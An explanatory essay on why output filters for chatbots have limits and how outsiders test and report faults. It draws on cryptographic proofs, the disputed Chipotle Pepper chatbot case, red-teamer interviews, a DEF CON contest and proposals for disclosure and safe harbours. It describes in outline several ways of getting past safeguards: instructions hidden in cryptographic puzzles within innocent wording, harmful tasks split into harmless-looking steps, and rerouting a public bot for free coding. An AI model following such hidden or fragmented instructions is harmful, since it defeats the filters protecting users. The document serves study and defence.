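The solution is 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can find it faster. They calculate (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, note that 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and get 2⁴ = 16. Anybody can factor 77, but a real puzzle uses a number so large that only the puzzle's maker knows its factors. Everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, and the maker chooses how many squarings there are.

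Nobody has proved that no other shortcut exists, though decades of experience suggest there isn't one. A large quantum computer could break this version, but cryptographers have proposed others that may resist it.

In outline, the proof starts with a program that imitates customers and uses random numbers to choose its words. One set of numbers might give "Could you suggest a pasta dish?" and another "What pasta could I make tonight?" Ball and colleagues replace those numbers with an instruction locked in a puzzle, which looks just as random, so the message still reads like an ordinary question about pasta. A model designed for this can recover the numbers from the wording, solve the puzzle and follow the instruction. A filter that could distinguish this message from an innocent one would have to tell the puzzle from random numbers without the time to solve it, which contradicts the assumption.

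Ordinary recipe bots don't look for puzzles in their customers' choice of words, as the model in Ball and colleagues' proof does. The researchers admit that their model "may exhibit contrived behavior", but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. In their 2026 paper, they add that an outside body's filter should work with any model, so a single counterexample is enough. This is a good argument against regulators relying on filters for models they can't inspect. It matters less to a company that has chosen one well-known model and can test it.

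Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore claims more than the theorem proves. The theorem shows that no weaker filter can protect certain models, but it doesn't show that this is true of every model. Still, some practical evidence suggests that the difference in computing power matters. In small experiments, Ball and colleagues found that many known jailbreaks passed two older guard models, and that disguising the text usually let more of them through.

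A second theorem shows that there are harmful answers that no efficient output filter can tell from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. But this proof constructs the measure of harm as well as the model, and the harm may only become apparent long after the answer. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that subtly steers a company away from certain clients. They also note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, as it is in a recipe with bleach.

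They conclude that a company can't separate a model's intelligence from its judgment and leave the judgment to an outside filter. This supports training the model itself to recognise danger. The theorems cover only filters outside the model, so they don't rule out checks that read the model's internal numbers, such as Anthropic's linear probe. Glukhov and colleagues doubt that such checks could provide a guarantee either.

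### Ordinary customers and determined users

Liam Hehir used no private code or puzzle to obtain the aromatic water mix, and a simple check would have stopped him. Customers who don't know about a hazard have even less reason to hide anything. The proofs therefore neither explain nor excuse the failures of the recipe bot and the teddy bear.

Suppose a filter receives 1,000 ordinary hazards and one message from a determined user that no filter can catch. If it misses 5 per cent of the ordinary hazards, 51 messages get through in total. If the company reduces that miss rate to 1 per cent, the total falls to 11. The proofs only rule out blocking the determined user's message.

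Glukhov and colleagues accept much of this in their 2024 paper. They say that attackers may not be able to find the undecidable cases reliably, and that demanding a guarantee against them may be too cautious. They are more worried about private codes and mosaic prompts, because a determined user could rely on those.

Separate answers can also be dangerous together by accident, for example when a customer asks a shop's assistant about bleach in the morning and, in the afternoon, about a descaler that reacts with it. The customer isn't hiding anything, so a filter that sees both conversations has a good chance of preventing the accident.

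### Making the task harder

A company can still make its product harder to misuse by giving the filter more time or the model less. In Ball and colleagues' argument, the puzzle has to take longer to solve than the filter can run, but no longer than the model can. If the filter can run for one second and the model for 100, a puzzle that takes between one and 100 seconds will work, and either change narrows that range. Filtering in two stages helps less here than it does with ordinary messages, because the hidden instruction looks innocent and the low-compute first stage would not send it on to the better one.

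Even an imperfect obstacle has some value. A customer who needs 12 separate conversations to learn about a sauce may give up or buy a cookbook, but someone planning serious harm may be more patient.

Watching accounts over time can reveal a pattern that no single message shows, such as one customer asking about the same sauce every day for a week. Glukhov and colleagues recommend monitoring users and controlling who has access to what, as companies do for other security problems. But a user can spread the questions over several accounts or different companies' models, so that no company sees them all. Monitoring also requires companies to keep customers' conversations, and it will sometimes flag a customer who is only interested in cooking.

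Judging whole conversations works when all the pieces are in the same conversation, as they were when Futurism asked Rufus about rope. It is harder when the filter doesn't know what harmful goal the pieces might add up to. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) assumes that nobody can list every harmful intention in advance, and notes that a user can spread the steps over time and across different tools. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) provides 253 harmful tasks for AI agents as test material for this problem. Each task breaks down into six steps on average, and the researchers showed the steps one at a time to three guard models to check that each looked harmless alone.

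The filter's designers also have to decide when it should step in. Almost every customer who asks one question about the sauce is innocent, but after the third question it is too late to prevent a leak. Stepping in earlier stops more leaks but also annoys more innocent customers.

The most reliable way to protect a secret is to keep it from the model. If the restaurant never gives its chatbot the sauce recipe, no series of questions can extract it, though the model may guess it. Removing general knowledge is much harder. Quanta Magazine calls training a model only on carefully selected text challenging at best, because developers now use nearly the whole internet. Removing information about household hazards could also make the model less safe, since a model trained on nothing about bleach and ammonia can't warn people not to mix them.

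### A closed menu

A company can avoid the limits these proofs establish by replacing free text with a closed menu, where customers choose from a fixed list of questions and staff check every answer before launch. Glukhov and colleagues describe a version of this in which the product becomes a large lookup table and no longer needs to run a language model.

With a menu, staff only have to judge a finite list of answers, so undecidability doesn't arise. Customers can't ask for an answer in a private code or hide a puzzle in their wording, because they don't write anything. Staff can also read the answers side by side and notice that three of them together reveal the sauce, though checking every combination soon becomes impractical on a long menu.

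Both the questions and the answers have to be fixed. A chatbot that could only say yes or no would still reveal the sauce to someone who could ask it anything. Each well-chosen question would halve the number of methods still possible, so 12 questions would be enough to find the right one among 2,160.

PAK'nSAVE's later list of groceries restricted only what users could enter, and it allowed far too many combinations for staff to check a recipe for each. A version that also restricted the output to a fixed set of recipes might offer 200 dishes, each adapted for four diets and three portion sizes, or 2,400 recipes in all. Checking them at ten minutes each would take one person 400 hours, or ten working weeks.

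That is affordable for a supermarket, but the result is essentially a searchable cookbook. A customer with half a cabbage, some leftover rice and an unusual allergy may find nothing suitable, and nobody can ask what to do when the sauce splits. Any mistakes the staff make also remain in the menu, so if they don't know that a dish is unsafe for a baby, every customer who chooses it will get the same bad advice.

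A company can restore some flexibility by letting customers type freely and using a model only to select the closest approved answer. The model can't invent a recipe, but it can choose the wrong one. A parent who asks for a toddler's lunch might get a salad meant for adults, with whole cherry tomatoes that a toddler could choke on.

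## The Chipotle chatbot and public testing by users

Staff can read every answer in advance if a chatbot chooses from a fixed list. But when it composes new answers, customers are often the first to see a failure, and the company may learn of it from social media, as PAK'nSAVE did when Liam Hehir posted a bleach recipe from its chatbot. Such posts can be accurate, misleading or forged, and a 2026 dispute over the chatbot of the American restaurant chain Chipotle shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell which.

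### A screenshot, a denial and a coding tool

Chipotle launched the chatbot, Pepper, in June 2020 to take orders through Facebook Messenger. Marketing Dive reported that customers could describe their meal in their own words and pay through Pepper. In a press release, Chipotle (2022) described Pepper as an example of its use of artificial intelligence.

In March 2026 a screenshot that appeared to show Pepper, Chipotle's chatbot, writing computer code went viral. CIO.com asked the company about it for *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot*, published on 9 April. Sally Evans, a communications manager at Chipotle, replied that the post "was Photoshopped" and that Pepper didn't use generative AI and couldn't write code. She didn't answer when CIO.com asked what Pepper did use and why the company believed the image was fake. The person who seemed to have posted it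 first didn't reply either, so CIO.com called the example unconfirmed.

In June, Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reported that a developer, Maksim Soltan, had found a way to connect other software to Pepper's service. Another developer, Rob Dezendorf, then used it to build a programming assistant called ChipotlAI Max. Downes (2026), in *ChipotlAI-Max*, quotes a claim on the project's page that Pepper could solve programming exercises and was "still live". According to Gizmodo, Chipotle soon changed its product so that the connection no longer worked.

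If the assistant worked as its makers said, a generative model must have been writing Pepper's replies by June, because a bot that only picks from prepared replies can't write new programs. Evans's description of Pepper would then have been wrong, unless Chipotle had changed the bot since April. The March screenshot would also be more believable, but it could still be fake, since people can forge a screenshot of something a product really does.

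The evidence from June also has gaps. Gizmodo relies largely on the developers, doesn't describe a test by its reporter and doesn't mention the April denial. More than 800 people had marked the project as a favourite, but its popularity doesn't show that it ran on Pepper. Chipotle's change suggests that there was a connection to close, but a company would want to close one whatever software was behind it. The 2022 press release doesn't help much, because "artificial intelligence" also covers older programs that recognise a question and choose a reply.

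Pepper could probably write code in June, but people still dispute whether the March image was genuine. Outsiders can no longer find out by trying the bot. Chipotle could have helped in April by checking its records for the conversation and explaining what it found.

### What a screenshot can and cannot prove

Anyone can fake a chatbot's answer by changing the text of the web page in their own browser and taking a screenshot. Fortune (2026) reports that a researcher checked the most viral screenshots from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in which the agents seemed to want private conversations. The researcher traced two of the three to people advertising messaging apps and found that the third showed a post that had never existed.

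Longer documents can be faked too. Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* describes a forged technical document, with charts and formulas, that initially fooled the reporter. Companies therefore have good reason to be suspicious of viral claims. Restaurant Business reports that about six Chipotle employees monitor social media from 7 a.m. to midnight, and that the company publicly rejected another viral claim as plainly wrong.

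A genuine screenshot may leave out earlier messages in which the user told the bot what to say. Even a complete one shows only that the failure happened once. Suppose 10,000 people each type the same request, and the bot fails 0.1 per cent of the time. Ten of them can post a genuine screenshot, and the rest have nothing interesting to share. Ten screenshots could also come from a bot that fails half the time and has 20 users.

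Repeating a request gives a better estimate of how often it produces a harmful answer, as long as the tester also counts the harmless answers. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed people who try to make language models fail. One of them had seen others get a toxic answer 12 times in 100 and call the model "12% toxic". With 100 independent attempts, the true rate for that request could plausibly be between about 6 and 20 per cent. The result can't be used to estimate the rate for other requests, and the tester had probably chosen that one because it worked.

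A failed attempt to reproduce an answer is weak evidence against it for the same reason. If a bot gives a dangerous answer one time in 20, the chance of seeing none in ten attempts is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, or 60 per cent

A journalist who fails to reproduce a result in ten tries shouldn't conclude that the original post was false, because the company may have changed the product without announcing it. Inie and colleagues' interviewees saw methods stop working from one week to the next, sometimes because developers had read about them online.

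### What a useful report contains

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems through which people can report faults in AI products. One of OpenAI's forms has seven fields, while a form from the research organisation MITRE has 53. A short form is easier to complete but may omit details the company needs to find the fault. Developers told the researchers that they needed to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user had reached the model, such as through a website or another company's product. Most forms asked only for the model's name, or left the other details to a free text box.

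A shop's customer usually can't find out which model is answering. They can still record enough for the company to look it up:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Date, time and country | The company can find the conversation in its logs and see which version was running |
| Website or app, its version, and settings such as a child's age | The same bot may behave differently elsewhere |
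| The whole conversation, starting with the first message | Readers can see whether the tester led the bot to its answer |
| The number of attempts, including those that produced nothing harmful | Readers get a rough failure rate |
| When the tester told the company, and what it replied | Readers know whether customers may still be at risk |

A screen recording is harder to fake than a picture, but it can still be faked. A report is much more convincing if an independent person gets the same result. Testers should also tell the company whether they have published the fault or plan to, because it may then need to act within hours. Recipients consider this critical for deciding what to handle first, but Longpre and colleagues found that only two of the 12 forms have a question about it.

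### When to leave out the dangerous text

A tester can privately send the company the whole conversation, which it needs to see. The public often doesn't need all of it, so the tester can publish a version that names the hazard without giving steps, quantities or the wording that got past a safeguard. Hehir's post revealed little that isn't on a bleach bottle's warning label. Publishing a detailed poison recipe, or a method that works on many forbidden subjects, would be riskier.

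*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) warns that if someone posts a powerful jailbreak on social media, criminals could use it before the developer blocks it. The paper proposes keeping full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but letting researchers describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the fault or a reasonable period has passed.

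When a hazard is accidental, a long delay in warning the public can do more harm than good. Suppose a recipe bot tells customers to serve prawns raw. Hardly anyone could use that information to hurt someone, but customers who hear about it can avoid the recipe. The tester should tell the company and warn the public at once, leaving out the recipe so that nobody follows it by mistake.

Some evidence is illegal to keep or send. If a product generates sexual images of children, a tester who saves one as proof may be committing a crime. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems explain this. FLARE-AI, the reporting tool they built, includes a question about such material at the start and directs the person to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the material.

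### Who tests chatbots, and why

Inie and colleagues carried out their 28 interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. They began with the people most active in online discussions and asked each to suggest others. The participants included security testers and researchers at Microsoft and Google, as well as students, an artist, a game designer and someone who managed stock at a cannabis farm. Inie and colleagues also approached 12 people who were not men, but only four agreed to take part.

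Most participants tested models in their own time because they were curious or enjoyed it. One asked, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Many also worried about what companies might build if nobody exposed the weaknesses. One described a website that generated illustrated children's stories. He had explained a possible attack to an acquaintance, who then got the site to produce pictures of beheadings. Others hoped for a job or attention on social media, and one said 100,000 people had seen one of his posts.

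Participants borrowed each other's ideas in group chats and were careful to give credit. Most non-professionals spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attempt. Few participants kept organised records, although many thought they should, and much of the community's knowledge existed only as scattered screenshots. This helps explain why public reports so often lack the details in the table.

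Inie and colleagues define this kind of testing as non-malicious, but they chose people who shared their methods openly and relied on what those people said about themselves. Criminals would be unlikely to volunteer. One of the early interviewees joined the research team and helped with the analysis. The study is good evidence of the motives testers can have, but not of how common each one is today.

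Dezendorf gave Gizmodo several reasons for ChipotlAI Max: it began as a joke, programmers were tired of paying for AI tools, and he had hoped Chipotle might suggest a marketing collaboration.

These motives influence what the public hears about. A poisonous sandwich recipe or a burrito bot that writes code makes a better joke than a recipe that omits a choking warning. Several of Inie and colleagues' participants doubted that the answers that got the most press coverage were the most harmful. Public testing is therefore likely to find strange requests quickly but miss the ordinary ones that put innocent users at risk, which a company still has to look for itself.

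### Testing together at DEF CON

An organised contest can provide the records that lone testers often lack. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes one held in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Over two days, 495 people tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with its filter WildGuard. They submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

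The organisers defined a flaw as behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and limits. They had deliberately made the documentation ambitious, which gave participants many claims to disprove. Judges asked whether each reported flaw was important, supported by the evidence and contrary to the documentation. The software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't submit one failure and hide 99 good answers.

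Judges sent most reports back at the first check, most often because the participant had shown a single example of a known kind of failure without evidence that it was systematic. On the first day, the judges introduced a $50 prize for interesting single examples, alongside $500 for evidence of a wider fault. So many people submitted individual jailbreaks that the judges stopped paying the $50 prize for them that evening. One security engineer, frustrated at first, learned to collect stronger evidence and left with $2,350.

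It makes sense to ask for a pattern of failures when the chatbot is a general research model, since people already know that it sometimes fails. But a shop or toy maker should investigate even a single dangerous answer.

The contest also exposed a mistake by its organisers. WildGuard should have triggered a fixed refusal when it detected a harmful request, but the organisers had set it to send the request back to OLMo with added instructions to refuse. This made jailbreaks easier, because OLMo could fail to follow those instructions. Testing the model and the filter separately would have missed the problem, because neither had changed.

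The rules of a contest also determine what participants look for. Inie and colleagues mention HackAPrompt, a worldwide competition in which players nearly always had to make a model print one particular sentence, and question whether this goal influenced the players' methods. Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025 also had a narrow scope, covering only chemical weapons. A lone tester can instead try the product that customers use, with its odd settings, and decide for themselves what might go wrong.

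Contests differ in how much the public learns from them. McGregor and colleagues published their own mistakes, and Anthropic reported that people had beaten its filter. OpenAI's 2026 contest on biological hazards, the GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty, required a non-disclosure agreement. Commenters on the technology forum Hacker News objected that participants would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their findings, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how serious the faults were, though some is reasonable when the subject is biological weapons.

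### What the law allows

After ChipotlAI Max appeared, people speculated that it violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 American law against unauthorised access to computers. Legal experts told Gizmodo that this was very unlikely, because Pepper was free and open to the public. Joseph DeMarco, a cybercrime lawyer, pointed out that nobody had guessed a password and compared using ChipotlAI Max to taking too many free cheese samples.

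Chipotle's terms of use forbid users to modify its services except as reasonably necessary for their intended purpose. Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor at Baruch College, said that connecting the bot to a programming tool had nothing to do with customer support. Chipotle might therefore have a claim for breach of those terms, though she thought it would struggle to prove much financial damage.

She thought Dezendorf took a greater risk by inviting other developers to do the same to other companies' bots and giving them instructions. That could help prove intent in a case under the 1986 law, and it gave more companies a reason to sue. Dezendorf told Gizmodo that the project was "definitely not legal", a stronger claim than any of the lawyers made.

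These opinions concern people who rerouted a service for their own use. DeMarco's argument seems to apply even more strongly to a customer who types an odd ingredient into a public recipe form. But no court has decided the question in Chipotle's case, and other countries have their own computer-misuse laws.

### Safe harbours and reporting channels

Legal uncertainty can discourage testers even if nobody sues them. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the main AI developers' terms prohibited much of what safety researchers do. They knew of researchers who had lost their accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. OpenAI had also argued in court that the New York Times' research into its model amounted to hacking. The evidence on how researchers felt came from informal conversations, so it can't show how many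 had given up.

The paper proposes that companies make two promises to people who test in good faith. Under a legal safe harbour, a company agrees not to sue them, treats their access as authorised and waives the terms that forbid such tests. Under a technical safe harbour, it agrees not to suspend their accounts, or to restore them after a fair appeal. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance, so that a company couldn't favour people it liked.

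In return, testers would have to report faults promptly, avoid other people's data, cause no disruption and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company couldn't be the sole judge of who had acted in good faith. Its promise would cover only civil claims, because a company can't protect anyone from criminal prosecution.

These promises also bind only the company that makes them. If OpenAI supplies the model behind a supermarket's bot, OpenAI's safe harbour doesn't stop the supermarket from enforcing its own terms. A shop or toy maker that wants outside help would need to publish a similar promise.

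In 2025 Longpre and more than 30 other researchers made a broader proposal. MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* quotes him as calling the existing situation "a little bit of the Wild West". MIT News lists three measures: standard reports, better ways for large AI companies to receive them, and a way to share information about faults between companies. Stanford HAI says the report template came with rules of good conduct. The Knight First Amendment Institute says sharing is needed because researchers often report a fault to one developer, and others with the same fault never hear of it.

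FLARE-AI puts part of this into practice by letting a person complete one form, with only six required fields, and send it to several developers, security agencies and public databases. The form covers general-purpose AI systems and accepts any kind of fault, so a tester could use it to report dangerous kitchen instructions from a recipe bot that runs on such a system. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledge that only a few organisations were receiving reports when they released FLARE-AI in July.

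The companies' own programmes are much narrower. In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with specific routes for reporting jailbreaks. Both offered to pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but testers had to apply and sign agreements that barred them from publishing without permission. Anthropic also had an unpaid programme for cyberattack jailbreaks, which was open to anyone and allowed publication at an agreed time. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for security faults.

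Barton-Cooper tried one of the alternatives in October 2025, when he emailed SpaceXAI's safety address redacted evidence that its model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply. He and Gleave both work in this field and would benefit from better-paid and more open programmes, but their description of the rules is still useful. It suggests that someone who finds a dangerous recipe can expect no reward from the programmes. OpenAI has a separate form for reporting harmful content, and Google lets users mark an answer as unsafe but doesn't confirm that anybody has read the complaint.

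### The companies' case against unrestricted testing

Companies have reasonable grounds for setting some limits on public testing. Criminals can use a published jailbreak before the company fixes it, and a company can't easily tell a researcher from someone who claims to be one. A test on a live service can also expose other customers' data or slow the service down.

Testing costs money too. In CIO.com's example, a programming request used about ten times as many tokens as a normal question. If 5 per cent of conversations cost ten times as much as the others, they account for about a third of the bill:

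(5 × 10) ÷ (5 × 10 + 95) ≈ 34 per cent

Asking a chatbot a short safety question 60 times costs the company far less than using it for programming every day. The company could therefore limit what it spends on each user without forbidding tests.

Staff also need time to read the reports. McGregor and colleagues compared judging each report to a small scientific review and found several whose claims didn't match the recorded data. A large reward might bring a small company more poor reports than it could handle.

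Google also argues that jailbreaks should stay out of its programme because a system designed for ordinary software faults doesn't suit problems whose solution "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Google may be right that the underlying weakness will take a long time to fix, but it can still use a report to block a particular method or warn other companies.

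Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that companies may also avoid recording faults because the records could later help someone sue them. This reason is harder to defend, because although it may protect the company in court, it leaves customers exposed to a danger that someone has already tried to report.

Banning tests discourages honest people more than criminals, who have already decided to ignore the rules. A shop could instead give testers a separate copy of its chatbot with a spending limit and no real customer data. The copy would need the same model, instructions and filter settings as the public version, because a single setting made jailbreaks easier at DEF CON.
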